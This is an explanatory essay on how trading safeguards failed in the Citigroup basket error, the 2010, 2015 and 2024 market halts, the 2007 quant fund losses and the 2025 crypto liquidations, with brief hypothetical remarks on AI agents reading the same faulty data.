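An earlier incident at Citigroup had exposed a related weakness. In January 2021, the firm asked its technologists to switch off some checks in its order router because the execution system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's block on duplicate orders, along with checks on volume and price. Nobody noticed until May, when the router generated more than a million orders in one share at about 600 a second. The exchange spotted the orders before Citigroup did. Citigroup's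 monitors had missed the problem because they relied on notifications from the duplicate-order block, and a lack of notifications could mean either that there were no duplicate orders or that the block was off.

Audits of individual controls can also overlook dependence between them. In November 2020 the firm's internal auditors examined 31 controls on the trader's desk and judged 61% of them effective. They found that 28 were manual, a useful warning about how much depended on people. But the percentage does not show whether two effective controls used the same feed. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reported better results for ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, although some had not made clear who was responsible for them. The published findings do not cover whether the controls shared data.

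### What the risk system added

At 9:07, the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected the desk to be $1.075 billion "long", meaning it would gain if prices rose. Instead, it was $800 million "short", meaning it would gain if they fell, and the short position was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

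The risk system worked because it calculated the desk's exposure from its actual positions, whereas PTE's value field repeated what the trader had typed. The risk system did not need the missing index price to show that the desk was selling far too much.

The Citigroup trader knew the client's trade, the planned hedge and the exposure that should result. Knight's staff, by contrast, had seen large positions on their risk monitor but could not quickly trace them. Citigroup's monitoring teams could see large orders, but they would have had to ask the trader whether the orders were intentional.

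This hardly counts as a safeguard working as planned, because the trader had opened the system for another reason and might have done so half an hour later. The system could show the error only after the selling had started, and nothing in the regulators' accounts suggests that it sent an alert when the desk's position changed direction.

### Would a limit on the basket have worked?

The FCA says the incident would not have happened if PTE had imposed a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since 2013, but Citigroup had never introduced it in Europe. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, and the London basket was 111 times that amount.

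However, a limit on value works only if the system can find the value, and the soft block's message on the same basket showed that it could not. The regulators do not explain how the New York block calculated a basket's value or what it did without a price. It would have let the basket through if it skipped the test when the price was missing, or if it used the same −1 and calculated a value of minus $58 million, well below the limit. If it failed closed, it would have stopped the basket, but also every legitimate basket that needed the feed until the price came back. On a desk with frequent data problems, traders would soon have asked for a way to bypass it.

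PTE could have avoided the problem by adding up the value of the individual orders, which did not require an index price. It evidently had usable prices for many of the stocks, because it blocked orders above $2 billion and later displayed a correct total for the orders that remained.

The FCA is probably right that a hard block would have cancelled the basket. The soft block fired even though it could not display the basket's value, so PTE either had the total from another source or treated a missing value as a breach. In either case, a hard block with the same trigger would have worked. But its success would have depended on how Citigroup built it, and setting a $4 billion limit alone would not have determined that.

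The evidence is stronger for the regulators' other proposal, a hard block on any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume. PTE already applied this block to orders that went straight to the order router, but not to those that passed through the execution algorithms. The FCA says the block would have cancelled every order in the basket. It compares the number of shares in an order with the number usually traded in a day, so it doesn't need a price. The volume data also seem to have been available, since many of the 711 warnings came from a soft version of the same check, set at 30%.

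Citigroup added both hard blocks in Europe on May 13. It set the basket limit at $4 billion, which would allow an order about 69 times as large as the trader intended. The volume limit, the new $250 million limit on single orders or a person would have to catch smaller mistakes.

### The same order from an AI agent

Suppose a language-model agent had entered this basket and checked its size by reading PTE's value field. It would have received −58,000,000, as the trader did. A second model reviewing the order using the same field would have received the same false figure. Both models could have approved the order, even if they came from different companies and reasoned in different ways.

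The pop-up might have been less of an obstacle to an AI agent, because software can read 711 warnings as easily as 18. An agent that received every field on the screen could also have noticed that the totals disagreed. But it would still have to treat the disagreement, or the words "cannot be found", as a reason to stop. If the firm allowed the agent to override soft blocks, a single decision could again override all 646 soft warnings.

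Comparing the orders sent to exchanges with the original order would have caught Knight's error but not Citigroup's, because Citigroup's original order was itself wrong. The firm could have compared the hedge with the client's trade, since a $444 billion basket was far too large to hedge an exposure of about $1 billion. The same comparison would work for an agent that hedges client trades, as long as the exposure comes from the firm's risk system and not from the agent.

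## Automatic pauses in US stock markets: 2010, 2015 and 2024

At Citigroup, one missing price weakened two checks inside a single firm. A pause in trading can leave a whole market short of prices, because a share that isn't trading has no current price, and it can also leave the market short of buyers. A program that switches itself off when prices fall protects its owner, but other investors may have been relying on it to buy.

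In the failures described so far, checks missed a harmful event. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, many firms' checks worked as their owners intended, but caused harm because so many of them acted within the same few minutes. US exchanges then introduced new pauses that apply to everyone at once. In 2015, old prices kept one of these pauses from starting, and in 2024, a data feed set off others by mistake.

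### May 6, 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. In their final report, published in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they traced the start of the crash to one large sale.

At 2:32 p.m., with the market already volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's execution algorithm targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

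Tying an order to volume usually keeps it from overwhelming the market. That afternoon, volume became a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, because high-frequency traders were passing contracts among themselves. These firms use programs that buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. According to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 9% of volume, the algorithm would have sold about 2,400 contracts in response to this trading, far more than the 200 or so that the traders had taken off the market.

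The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Orders to buy E-minis shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard, called Stop Logic, halts trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points, or about half a percent. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, or to buy once it rises to one. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. An auction then set the restart price. Prices steadied immediately, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

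According to the CFTC, the mutual fund company's algorithm was still selling as prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on the seller stopping. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to notice how low the price was, but one recovery cannot prove this because nobody knows what would have happened without the pause.

Individual shares had no pause that applied on every exchange, and many kept falling. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Firms told the investigators that they had considered whether the price data was wrong and how close they were to their risk and position limits. They also worried that exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them holding half of a hedged position. Some firms returned with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant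 number left the market altogether.

Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving, including many stop orders from retail customers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

Each firm had sensible reasons to pause, and a study of any one firm would probably have concluded that its safeguard worked. Suppose ten dealers each offer to buy 1,000 shares, and in a falling market each dealer's system is paused a tenth of the time. On average, buy orders for 9,000 shares remain, whether or not the pauses are related. But all ten dealers are paused at once only one ten-billionth of the time if they pause independently, compared with a tenth of the time if they all use the same price trigger. The official investigators similarly wrote that one firm's withdrawal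 may hardly matter, but a crisis can develop if many withdraw at the same time.

### Had the fast traders left, or were they full?

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They picked the 16 most active accounts from those that kept buying and selling while holding little, and called them High Frequency Traders. They compared the change in this group's holdings each second with the change in price. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, but it changed for a slower group of about 190 accounts, which they called Market Makers.

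The study explains why buyers could run short even if the fastest traders behaved as usual. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower group never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy. Shortly before the futures pause, the 16 accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further.

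A cap on holdings works much like a pause, because a trader who reaches it stops buying. The cap applies every day, but it goes unnoticed until someone needs to sell more than the traders' caps allow them to hold. This may describe the futures market on May 6, 2010 better than a sudden withdrawal by trading algorithms does.

However, the study covers only completed trades, not orders that traders cancelled or never sent, so it cannot rule out that the fast traders withdrew some of their offers to buy. It also covers only the E-mini, whereas the firms' pauses did most of their damage in shares and funds. The two accounts therefore fit together fairly well, with limited capacity in the futures market and widespread withdrawal from shares and funds. They are not fully independent, because the official investigators drew partly on an early version of the study.

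Other researchers have stressed different causes, which Kirilenko and colleagues summarise. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs, hours before the crash, that market makers risked trading with better-informed investors. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual link between the E-mini and SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, may have broken down. If so, buyers in one market could not support prices in the other. Nanex, a data company, argued that the big seller never sent orders that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which do. The London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing E-mini orders that he meant to cancel. Prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

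These explanations differ on what started the fall, but none contradicts the official finding that many firms stopped buying shares at about the same time.

### How limit up-limit down works

After the crash, the exchanges and the SEC adopted a common rule for individual shares and funds, called limit up-limit down. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how the rule worked at the time.

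The rule bans trading outside a price band around a reference price. The reference price starts as the share's opening price on the exchange that lists it. It then resets to the average price of the past five minutes' trades whenever that average differs from it by at least 1%. For large companies and actively traded funds, the band was 5% either way for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes and the last 25. For most other securities, the band was twice as wide.

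If the lowest price any seller will accept for a share drops to the bottom of its band and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading in it stops for at least five minutes on every exchange and off-exchange venue. The same happens if the highest offer to buy rises to the top of the band and stays there that long.

Because the reference price follows the market, the rule responds to how fast a price moves, not how far. If a large company's share loses 1% a minute around midday, the five-minute average is about 2.5% above the latest price. The delay in updating may put the reference price up to 1% higher still, but the share remains inside its 5% band and could lose 26% in half an hour without a pause.

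A second rule stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. Market-wide halts began after the 1987 crash, and a 2013 change lowered the trigger to 7%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Stock trading in U.S. will pause if S&P 500 reaches 7 percent* (2015). Because the fall is measured from a fixed point, a slow decline can trigger this halt too.

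### August 24, 2015: a market-wide halt that used Friday's prices

On Monday, August 24, 2015, US shares fell steeply at the opening after heavy selling in Asia. National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) reports that SEC staff published their analysis in late December. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of that analysis, which describes how a fall of 8% did not trigger the market-wide halt.

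Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. On the NYSE, staff help set opening prices, particularly on volatile days, and that morning many of its shares opened late. The exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists by 9:35, and 86% by 9:45. Taking a few extra minutes to find buyers is reasonable for any one share, but the delays affected the S&P 500 index. The company that calculates it generally used the latest trade on each share's listing exchange. For NYSE shares that had not yet opened, that trade was from Friday. If half of an index by value has not opened and the other half has fallen 8%, the published index falls only 4%.

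| Measure of the US market | Largest fall from Friday's close | Prices behind it |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index, as published | 5.2% | Latest trades on each share's listing exchange |
| E-mini futures | 7% | Futures trades |
| SPY | 7.8% | Trades in the fund |
| Value of the shares SPY holds | 8% | Latest trades on any exchange |

The rule used the published index, so it did not trigger a halt. The NYSE's late openings had weakened this separate safeguard by leaving it with old prices. As at Citigroup, the missing information was available elsewhere, because other exchanges were already trading the same shares. Limit up-limit down handled this gap better. When a listing exchange had not opened a share within five minutes, it used the average price on other markets.

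A market-wide halt might not have helped. SPY reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt might have interrupted the recovery. But no halt occurred because old prices kept the index above the trigger, not because anyone had considered that risk.

The choice of reference price also mattered for individual companies. Six of the 41 largest fell more than 20% below Friday's close soon after they opened, but only one of the six triggered a pause. Limit up-limit down measured their falls from Monday's opening price, which could already be well below Friday's close. A share that opened 12% down and then lost another 10% would be almost 21% below Friday's close but would have only just reached the edge of its opening band.

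### Funds that lost their prices

Limit up-limit down did produce 1,278 pauses that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 were in other securities. Most exchange-traded products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

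An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because dealers profit from any gap. When the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. To do this, they need current prices for those shares and must be able to trade them. The InvestmentNews report links the drop in ETF prices to the late openings, which meant that nearly half of the securities held by ETFs were not trading on the NYSE at the opening. Orders to buy or sell exchange-traded products near the market price were more than 90% below their usual level for that time of day.

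Traders could not rely on the futures market either as they worked out what shares should cost just before the opening. The E-mini had hit its own 5% limit and was paused from 9:25 to 9:30.

When a fund paused, its own price also became unavailable. An SEC memo (2017), based on an exploratory analysis by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, found that pausing an ETF also paused the options on it, which then went longer without firm quotes. The gap between buying and selling prices for options on SPY widened twelvefold. Investors use options to protect against price falls, so some lost a means of protection as well as the fund's price.

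Restarting trading was also difficult. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* describes how NYSE Arca, which lists most US ETFs, used price collars in its reopening auctions to limit how far a fund's price could move. Financial Advisor reports that SEC staff found the narrow collars slowed the recovery of ETF prices and may have caused further halts.

For example, suppose selling has pushed a fund worth $95 down to $70, where it pauses, and the auction collar lets the price rise by at most 5%. (These figures are invented.) The fund reopens at $73.50. Buyers know it is worth more and bid it up to the top of its 10% band, at $80.85, where it pauses again. The next auction can raise it to $84.89 and the next band to $93.38, where it pauses a third time before it can reach $95. The last two pauses stop buyers from correcting a price that is still too low, even though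 the band and the collar, which are both meant to prevent bad prices, work as designed at every step.

Something like this probably explains why trading in individual funds paused repeatedly. The ICI, the fund industry's trade body, says some halts came within a minute of a security opening or reopening.

Missing share prices cannot be the whole explanation, because a large ETF that tracks Nasdaq companies was also extremely volatile even though every Nasdaq share opened on time. Gerig and Murphy compared 926 ETFs, of which 231 paused. The quarter of ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The same comparison for drops in available orders gave a ratio of five. They did not test whether the funds' holdings had opened, so their results neither support nor rule out an effect from late openings.

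Their strongest result is that the quarter of ETFs that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. An investor who could not sell one S&P 500 fund would naturally turn to another, which was also the kind of fund most likely to be paused. A fund's size, usual trading volume and usual number of orders did not predict whether it would pause, so they would have been little help to a firm choosing a backup fund that it could still trade that morning.

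Gerig and Murphy also report that a model with four variables perfectly separated 20 very similar US share funds into those that paused and those that did not. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the model used four variables to separate so few funds.

### June 3, 2024: wrong bands from one feed

All US exchanges apply the same price band to a given share. If each exchange set its own band, a share might pause on one and keep falling on another. For NYSE-listed shares, the bands come through a data feed run by the Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which combines prices from every exchange into one stream. An error in this feed therefore reaches all the exchanges.

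On June 3, 2024, the feed carried wrong price bands for some shares between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. In a notice quoted by The Stack, the CTA wrote that the problem "may have been related to a new software release". The NYSE said in its own notice that the bands had triggered halts in some shares.

The best known was the class A share of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. It closed on Friday at $627,400 and appeared on Monday at $185.10, down 99.97%, according to Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024). A correct band of 5% around Friday's close would have barred any trade below about $596,000, so the faulty bands apparently let through trades they should have blocked. They also paused trading in some shares unnecessarily.

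Some traders doubted that the wrong bands could explain the prices. Joe Saluzzi, in a post reproduced by Markets Media (2024), pointed out that a sell order should have had to fill every higher offer to buy before trading at such a price. This is a good objection. The notices explain the halts better than they explain the $185.10 price, and nothing in them answers Saluzzi's point.

During the event, nobody could easily tell a false halt from a genuine one. The Lewiston Tribune (2024) reported that the CTA listed 40 securities that the faulty bands might have affected, while FTF News quotes a figure of 49 paused securities. If both figures are right, at least nine of the paused securities had correct bands, and their pauses may have been warranted. The NYSE had to review the halts afterwards and decide which trades to cancel.

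Berkshire was halted from 9:50 until 11:35, more than an hour after the CTA had fixed the bands, according to *Berkshire Hathaway resumes trade after NYSE glitch showed shares down 99.97%*. The first trade after the halt was at $648,000. Fortune (2024) reported that at 9 p.m. the NYSE announced it would cancel every erroneous trade at or below $603,718.30. That cutoff was only 3.8% below Friday's close. Anyone who had bought at $600,000 that morning had to wait until the evening to learn that the purchase would be cancelled. Similar uncertainty had kept firms out of the market in 2010.

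A check against the class B share price could have exposed the error at once. An owner can exchange one class A share for 1,500 class B shares, so the two prices normally move together, and the class B share was down just 1.1%. The class B price came through the same feed, so this check would have failed in a complete outage. It would have worked during this fault because the CTA's list of affected securities did not include the class B share.

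The CTA fixed the problem by switching to a second data centre, which was still running the previous version of the software. If it had updated both centres that morning, the backup would probably have published the same wrong bands. At Knight, though, restoring old software had made matters worse.

### Stopping separately and stopping together

When a market maker pauses, it withdraws its offers to buy, but sellers can keep selling. A market-wide halt stops the sellers too. Everyone knows when the halt began and how long it will last, and buyers can place orders for the reopening. Firms that pause by themselves don't announce when they will return, which may lead the remaining firms to leave too.

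Market-wide halts use a shared trigger by design, because if exchanges halted independently, selling would move to whichever was still open. The same problem arises across related markets. In 2010, futures recovered after the pause in futures trading, but the pause did not stop shares from trading at absurd prices.

Some evidence suggests that market-wide halts work. They were triggered four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. A study by WFE Research, summarised by Markets Media, found that on average, after trading resumed, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. It also found that traders held back just before the halts, which is evidence against the concern that people rush to sell before a halt. WFE Research is part of the exchanges' trade association, and four halts in one month are a small sample. Conditions might also have improved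 over time without the halts.

Common halts make every exchange follow the same signal, so a single wrong input can prevent a necessary halt everywhere or start an unnecessary one. The same weakness appeared in 2015 and 2024. Adding exchanges does not help if they all follow that signal. Protection has to come from how the signal is produced, for example by calculating it in two ways and comparing the results.

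An AI trading system that learns from ordinary days may have seen very few pauses, and may treat a fund's last price before a halt as current. A simple rule outside the AI can prevent this by labelling the price as old. Deciding when the system should stop trading is harder. Eden Simmer's advice to shut the machine off in a volatile market is sound for Pimco, but it would be worse advice if every large buyer followed it in the same minute. The firms that left the market together in 2010 didn't need common software to do so, because they were all reacting to the same prices. If several firms let copies of one language model decide when to pause, they could also react to the same misreading of the news. That danger is hypothetical for now, since FMSB found no AI in the control layer at the firms it consulted.

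A pause at least does not add to the selling, whereas a loss limit that forces a firm to close its positions does.

### What changed after 2015

Exchanges responded inconsistently in August 2015, and within a year they were working to harmonise their trading halts, according to Compliance Week (2016). NYSE's review, *Strengthening U.S. equity*, called for price bands to be in force whenever a share reopened, common rules for reopening auctions, and better alignment of halts in shares, funds and futures. NYSE had reason to want changes, because SEC staff had criticised its late openings and the collars at NYSE Arca.

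In January 2017, the SEC approved a revised version of the twelfth amendment to limit up-limit down. Other exchanges must now wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share after a pause, and nobody may resume trading without a price band. This closed a gap in protection but made every exchange more dependent on the listing exchange. If a technical problem keeps the listing exchange from reopening a share, and it has not halted the share for regulatory reasons, the operator of the price feed publishes bands three times as wide as usual so that trading can resume elsewhere.

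Under the tenth amendment, if a share opens without any trade in the opening auction, its first reference price is now the previous day's close on the listing exchange. This is sensible for a rarely traded share on a calm morning, but on a morning like August 24 it could place the band around a badly outdated price, much as Friday's prices kept the S&P 500 too high.

The exchanges made limit up-limit down permanent in 2019 and stopped doubling the bands in the first 15 minutes of trading. Narrower bands at the opening catch extreme prices sooner, but they may also cause more pauses when prices are moving for good reasons. Of the 231 ETFs in Gerig and Murphy's sample that paused in 2015, 180 first paused in those 15 minutes, even with the doubled bands.

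NYSE's April 2025 text of the *LULD Plan* still relies on a central processor to calculate and publish the price bands, as it did when the feed failed in 2024. The bands apply to a security regardless of who trades it, so orders from the AI agents that retail brokers began admitting in 2026 are subject to the same limits as any others. But the bands apply only during regular trading hours, normally 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. An agent that trades overnight has to rely on its own limits, its broker's limits and any safeguards the overnight venue provides.

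## Loss limits that force sales: quantitative funds in 2007 and crypto exchanges in 2025

When a loss limit makes one firm sell into a falling market, the sale can push a second firm over its own limit. In August 2007, quantitative stock funds suffered heavy losses within days of each other, probably because they held similar stocks. On October 10, 2025, crypto exchanges closed a record $19 billion of customers' positions. The largest exchange, Binance, also closed some positions because it valued customers' collateral at prices found almost nowhere else.

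### How one fund's limit reaches another

In a simple case, a fund buys $80 of shares with $10 of its own money (its equity) and $70 of borrowed money. Its leverage, or assets divided by equity, is 8, the most its lender allows. A second fund has the same shares, debt and leverage limit.

Share prices then fall 2%. Each fund's shares are now worth $78.40, but it still owes $70, so its equity falls to $8.40 and its leverage rises to 9.3. It may now hold only $67.20 of shares, so it sells $11.20 worth and pays the proceeds to the lender. If the two sales push the price down another 1%, each fund loses about 67 cents on its remaining shares and must sell about $4.70 more.

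A fund at this limit has to sell $7 of assets for every $1 it loses, because the loss lowers its assets by $1 but lowers the assets it may hold by $8.

How much further the price falls depends on how easily the market absorbs the shares. If each dollar of sales keeps moving the price by the same percentage as in the first round, the sales get smaller each round, and the price ends up about 1.7% below where the original fall left it. In a thinner market, where each dollar moves the price twice as far, the extra fall is about 6%. If only one of the funds had a limit, the extra fall in the first market would be about 0.6%. The extra fall with two limits is more than twice as large because each fund's sales force the other to sell more.

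A loss on another investment can start the selling even when share prices are steady. Suppose the first fund loses $1 on an unrelated mortgage investment. Its equity drops to $9, so it may hold only $72 of shares and has to sell $8. In the same market as before, that sale lowers the price by about 0.36%. The second fund, which owns no mortgages, loses 29 cents on its shares and has to sell $2 of them.

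### August 2007: funds that held the same shares

Something like this may have happened in the second week of August 2007 to quantitative funds, which pick investments by computer model. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they held some shares and sold others short in equal value, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. Newspapers reported that one Highbridge fund had lost 18% by August 8 and that a Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30% in a week.

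The funds kept their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type on 3,724 US shares. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The size of each position was

position in a share = −(R − M) / N

where R is the share's return the day before, M is the average return of all the shares and N is the number of shares. The strategy makes money when yesterday's losers bounce back. It loses when they keep falling, as they would if a large holder spent several days selling them, so its losses can reveal a forced sale.

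Khandani and Lo had no data on the funds' borrowing and estimated it from the strategy's shrinking profits. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. To earn in 2006 what it had earned in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. (They count long and short positions together, so 8 to 1 means $4 of each for every $1 of capital.)

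| Day in August 2007 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

A fund that started Tuesday with $100 and earned the returns at 8-to-1 leverage would have had about $75 on Thursday evening and $93 on Friday. If it had closed its positions on Thursday evening, it would have stayed at about $75.

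Khandani and Lo propose that somebody sold one or more large market-neutral portfolios in a hurry on Tuesday and Wednesday. The seller may have lost money on mortgages and faced a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Many of those funds then cut their risk before Thursday, voluntarily or because they had broken their lenders' limits, a response Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

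The pattern of returns fits this account well. The S&P 500 rose on the first two days, so investors were not selling shares in general. The rebound on Friday suggests the sellers had finished, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. Losses were worst among certain groups of medium-sized companies, which large funds would have favoured because the strategy earned little on the biggest companies and the smallest were hard to trade in volume.

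The competing funds had reasons to hold similar shares. They searched the same historical data for patterns, and many used commercial risk models from the same few suppliers. Khandani and Lo illustrate the danger with a deliberately arbitrary strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. If enough funds followed it and one had to sell quickly, all of them would lose money, however good or bad the strategy was.

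The share prices and reported fund losses are observations. The returns in the table come from a simulation, and the forced sale is inferred from those returns. Khandani and Lo had no trading or lending records from the funds and called their hypotheses tentative. They could not rule out that several managers had chosen to borrow less at the same time. Whether the sale was forced or voluntary affects who was at fault, but either kind could have set off what followed.

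In a follow-up study using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) put the main sale earlier, between the opening and 1 p.m. on Monday, August 6, after a smaller one on August 1. They also found signs that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on August 8, which would have left fewer buyers for the funds' shares. The trade records give better evidence of timing, but Khandani and Lo still inferred the sales from simulated strategies.

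The funds were less exposed to trouble in other markets in 1998. In August of that year, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing and lenders were forcing sales in bond markets, yet the same simulated share strategy mostly made money. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more firms held both credit investments and share portfolios, and that the share strategies had attracted more money and used more leverage. A risk manager who relied on the 1998 record would have seen little danger of bond losses spreading to these funds.

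### When a risk model adds to the risk

The leverage limit in the two-fund example stays at 8, but many real limits tighten as markets become more volatile because they depend on a value-at-risk model. Such a model estimates a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, perhaps one day in a hundred. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) shows that if a firm must hold enough capital to cover that loss, its maximum leverage is 1 divided by the value at risk per dollar of assets. An estimate of 12.5 cents per dollar gives a limit of 8.

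Suppose the 2% fall leads the model to raise its estimate to 16 cents. The limit drops to 6.25, so a fund with $8.40 of equity may hold only $52.50 of shares. It has to sell $25.90, more than twice as much as before. The larger sale moves prices further, which can raise the next estimate again, because the model is now measuring volatility partly created by its own limit.

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare this with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed violently when it opened in 2000. People normally walk out of step, so their small sideways pushes cancel out. When the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which pushed it further. The engineers found that the bridge moved little with 156 people on it but a great deal with 166. An estimate that treated each walker as independent would have put the chance of thousands walking in step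 at almost zero.

The same paper describes an earlier case. Before the crash of October 1987, funds with around $100 billion followed "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices fell in order to cap losses. Each fund planned its sales as though the market could absorb everyone's. From October 14 to 16 the market dropped about 10%, and the funds' rules required $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell when the market opened on Monday, October 19, the day of the crash.

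In their 2013 chapter, Danielsson and colleagues build a mathematical model to isolate the effect of the limits. The financial firms in the model are indifferent to risk, but their value at risk may not exceed their capital. When the firms have plenty of capital, they absorb other investors' sales, which steadies prices. As losses use up the capital, the limits force the firms to sell, and prices become more volatile than they would be without the limits. Unrelated assets begin to fall together because the same firms are selling them. In an earlier simulation by Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, widespread use of such limits made price slumps deeper and longer.

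The model shows how a limit can create risk, but not how much risk real limits create, because it is only roughly calibrated and by design excludes every other cause of a crisis. Its result about calm markets may be more useful to anyone designing checks. Steady prices produce low risk estimates, which allow more borrowing, so the limit is loosest just before it is needed. Buying risk models from different suppliers would help only a little if they all calculate volatility from the same recent prices.

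### October 2025: how a crypto exchange closes a losing position

In 2007 a lender might have given a fund hours or days to reduce its borrowing. Crypto exchanges use software to force traders to reduce theirs. Much of the trading on these exchanges is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Chitra (2025) notes in *Autodeleveraging* that some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago.

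Chitra gives the example of a trader who posts $1,000 of collateral and takes a $10,000 position that gains if the price rises. A 10% fall would use up the collateral, so the exchange's liquidation engine, the software that closes failing positions, is set to act after a 9% fall. If it closes the position at that price, $100 of the collateral is left. If the price drops straight to 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

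The exchange covers such shortfalls from an insurance fund, which it can build up from the money left over in successful liquidations. If the fund cannot cover them all, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging, which closes profitable positions on the other side of the market. Most exchanges start with the traders who have the highest combination of profit and leverage. This protects the exchange but can hurt careful traders. For example, a trader who owns bitcoin and has bet against it with futures is protected against a fall in its price. If the exchange closes the futures position during a crash, the trader is left with unprotected bitcoin and may sell it.

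Exchanges used all of these safeguards on October 10, after President Trump threatened new tariffs. CoinDesk puts the liquidations at $19.16 billion, and CoinGecko puts $3.21 billion of them in a single minute, at 21:15 UTC. These figures measure the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. At 10x leverage, traders would have put up $1.9 billion in collateral for $19 billion of positions. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, from the investor newsletter insights4vc, counts 1.62 million liquidated accounts and estimates that 87% of the positions were bets on rising prices. It also says Binance used about $188 million from its insurance funds to cover bad debts.

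The exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions by automatic deleveraging in 12 minutes, according to Chitra. He calculates that this cost profitable traders $45.0 million to $51.7 million more than the exchange needed to cover its shortfall. He also proves that no deleveraging rule can fully keep the exchange solvent, protect its future revenue and treat traders fairly at the same time. But his calculation compares Hyperliquid's method with others that would have covered the same shortfall, so a better rule could still have reduced traders' losses.

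### One token price behind several safeguards

Binance let customers post various tokens as collateral. These included USDe, which the company Ethena designed to stay at $1, and WBETH and BNSOL, which represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and SOL. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Binance valued such collateral using prices on its own market rather than on larger markets elsewhere.

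That evening USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance while its price on other platforms barely moved. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* puts WBETH's lowest price at about $431, although ether never fell below $3,435. BNSOL fell to about $35, while SOL's low was $169. Ethena's founder said the company kept redeeming USDe throughout and processed $2 billion of withdrawals in 24 hours, according to The Defiant. He has an interest in defending the token, but the steady price elsewhere supports his account.

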